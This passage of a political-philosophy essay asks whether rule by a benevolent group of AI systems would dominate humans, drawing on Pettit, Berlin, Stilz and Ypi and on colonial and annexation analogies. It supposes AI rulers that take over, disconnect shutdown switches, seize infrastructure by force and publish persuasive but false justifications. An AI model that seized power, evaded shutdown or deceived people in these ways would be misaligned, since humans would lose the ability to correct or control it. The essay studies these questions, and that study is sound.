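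Whether binding AI rulers to a constitution would end domination depends on what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. On the procedural view, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. On the democratic view, it is arbitrary unless the people it affects control it, directly or indirectly. Suppose several independent AI systems enforced a constitution against one another so reliably that no single system could break it, but humans had no power to amend it. On the procedural view, none of these systems would dominate humans, even though humans had no control over them. On the democratic view, humans would still be dominated by whoever could change the constitution, or by all the systems together.

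The procedural view makes it much easier for weaker people to be free. Young children can't enforce their own rights, but courts and social workers can enforce those rights for them. The drawback is that people may have to live forever under rules they dislike.

Democratic control requires more of people. In Pettit's version, officials must give public reasons for their decisions, everyone must have an equal chance to challenge those reasons, and impartial bodies must hear the challenges. An AI group could easily publish reasons, but people would find it harder to tell whether these were its real reasons, because a much more capable system could write a convincing justification for almost anything. People might also win a challenge and find that nobody could make the AI group comply.

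A check also has to keep working when circumstances change, including when the ruler no longer wants it. A shutdown switch, for example, is not a check if the AI group can disconnect it at any time. Keeping the ability to feed themselves and run their own power stations protects people against neglect, but not against a ruler that can take the farms and power stations by force.

### Annexation and colonial rule

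Whole peoples can also have benevolent rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary colony whose imperial rulers have unlimited authority but seldom use it. The colonists rebel, and their new government passes more laws and interferes in their lives more than the empire did. If freedom were only non-interference, independence would have made them less free, but most people think it made the nation freer. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonies were in a state of servitude, because a parliament with the power to take one penny from them could also take their last penny.

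The gain for each colonist is less obvious. Berlin quotes the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who asked why a man should care whether a popular government or a monarch crushes him. Someone whom the new government ignores or mistreats may be no freer than before.

The puzzle is harder if the foreign ruler offers equal citizenship. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman argue in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009) that it is wrong to annex a legitimate state by force, even if the annexing state would protect everyone's rights equally well. Suppose a country with 90 million voters annexes one with 10 million and gives everyone a vote. An annexed citizen's share of the vote falls from one in 10 million to one in 100 million. Both shares are tiny, so her loss of influence seems too small to explain the wrong. Yet the 10 million together fully controlled their government and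 can now be outvoted on everything. Altman and Wellman conclude that self-determination belongs to the group, and that annexing the group's state disrespects its members' ability to govern themselves.

Anna Stilz, another political philosopher, argues that the loss falls on individuals. She asks why it would have been wrong for the Allies to annex parts of Germany after the Second World War if they had governed them justly. She answers that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own shared judgements, not merely ones that treat them well. Those who can't see the government as theirs in any way are alienated from the rules that shape their lives.

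In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. A colonized people can still object on this ground if they become richer, because they had no equal say in setting the terms.

A benevolent AI group that gave humans no votes would resemble a colonial power. If humans and AI systems had equal votes but AI systems were 99% of voters, AI rule would be more like annexation with equal citizenship. Kolodny's objection to inferiority would then largely disappear, as in the vote on the dam. Altman and Wellman's objection would remain if AI systems had imposed the union by force, and Stilz's would remain if humans could not see the common government as their own.

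A people's loss doesn't have to make any member worse off, unless everything people can complain about is a loss of well-being. Kolodny holds that if there is an objection to a social structure, some individual must have it on their own behalf. Pettit is likewise willing to assume that the domination of a group matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. But an individual can object to her standing without claiming that her life goes badly. On Stilz's account, members who care about self-government may lose something that matters in their own lives, while a member who sincerely endorses the foreign government may lose little.

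People have occasionally voted on such a choice. Newfoundland gave up self-government in 1934 because it was close to bankruptcy, and a British-appointed commission ran it for the next fifteen years. In a referendum in June 1948, only about 14% of voters wanted to keep the commission, although incomes had risen sharply during the war. About 45% wanted self-government back and 41% wanted to join Canada. In a second vote the following month, joining Canada won with 52%. Berlin would expect the commission's poor result. But a majority then chose to become a small part of a much larger country, which offered them family allowances and pensions as well as a vote.

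Unlike Newfoundland, humanity has never governed itself as a single people. People live in about two hundred states, many of which give their citizens no real say. If a benevolent AI group took over, a citizen of a democracy would lose a share in self-government, while a citizen of a dictatorship would exchange one ruler she couldn't remove for another. Berlin would think she might still mind, because the dictator was at least one of her own people.
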